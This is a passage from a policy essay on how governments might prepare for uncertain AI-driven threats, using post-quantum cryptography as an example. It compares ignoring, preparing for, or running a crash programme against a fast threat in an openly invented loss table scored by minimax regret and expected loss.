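A government that rushed everything onto the new standards could also regret it, because it might have to move again. On 30 November, Anthropic published research on a theoretical quantum attack against the mathematics behind two of those standards. The attack isn't practical, but Otto quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. The NSA's answer is "crypto-agility", which means building systems so that their owners can replace the algorithm without replacing the machine. This is a textbook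 hedging action, and it seems better than relying on any one standard.

Luck also helped. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing them (quoted in Willison, 2026). If the same discoveries had come in 2010, there would have been no tested standards to switch to.

Better encryption is an easier case than most shifts in the balance of power because it threatens nobody's ability to retaliate, so a rival has little reason to answer it with an attack. The people who set the pace also knew the weaknesses, even if the public didn't. A government deciding how to respond to a possible AI breakthrough in another country may have neither advantage.

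### When the safe choice is too weak

Preparing has won under most of the rules so far, partly because of the numbers in the table. Critics of "no-regret" measures, which are worth taking whether or not the threat is real, suspect that preparing also wins real debates partly because of the numbers assumed. A policy that even people who dismiss the threat will accept is probably cheap and mild, so it may do very little if the threat is real.

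The table can represent this worry with one more scenario, in which the threat is real and arrives too fast for ordinary preparation. The losses are again invented.

| Response | Real and slow | Real and fast | Not real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Prepare | 40 | 95 | 2 |
| Crash programme | 30 | 50 | 20 |

Under minimax regret, the crash programme is now the best choice, because its largest regret is 20, against 45 for preparing. The choice based on expected loss changes less easily. If the threat has a 50% chance of being real, the crash programme is better when the fast version accounts for more than about 23% of that chance. If the threat has a 20% chance of being real, the crash programme is never the best choice. At that probability, if the threat would certainly be fast, preparing is slightly worse than ignoring it (20.6 units against 20), because the government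 has paid for preparations that hardly work.

The critics have a point, but it supports a crash programme only for someone who thinks the threat is fairly likely as well as fast. Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI by 2029 or earlier, and Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their preparations would come too late on timelines that short. They take this as a reason to start immediately with whatever can be finished quickly. That is reasonable, though measures that can be finished quickly may still be too weak.

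A government can do better by asking how much of the loss each preparation would prevent if the worried experts were right. A new office that monitors AI progress may pass every test of robustness and still leave the government with no response when it detects a breakthrough. The office would be more useful if the same budget also paid for the parts of a stronger response that take years to build and give a rival little cause for fear, such as spare command links and sites for mobile launchers.
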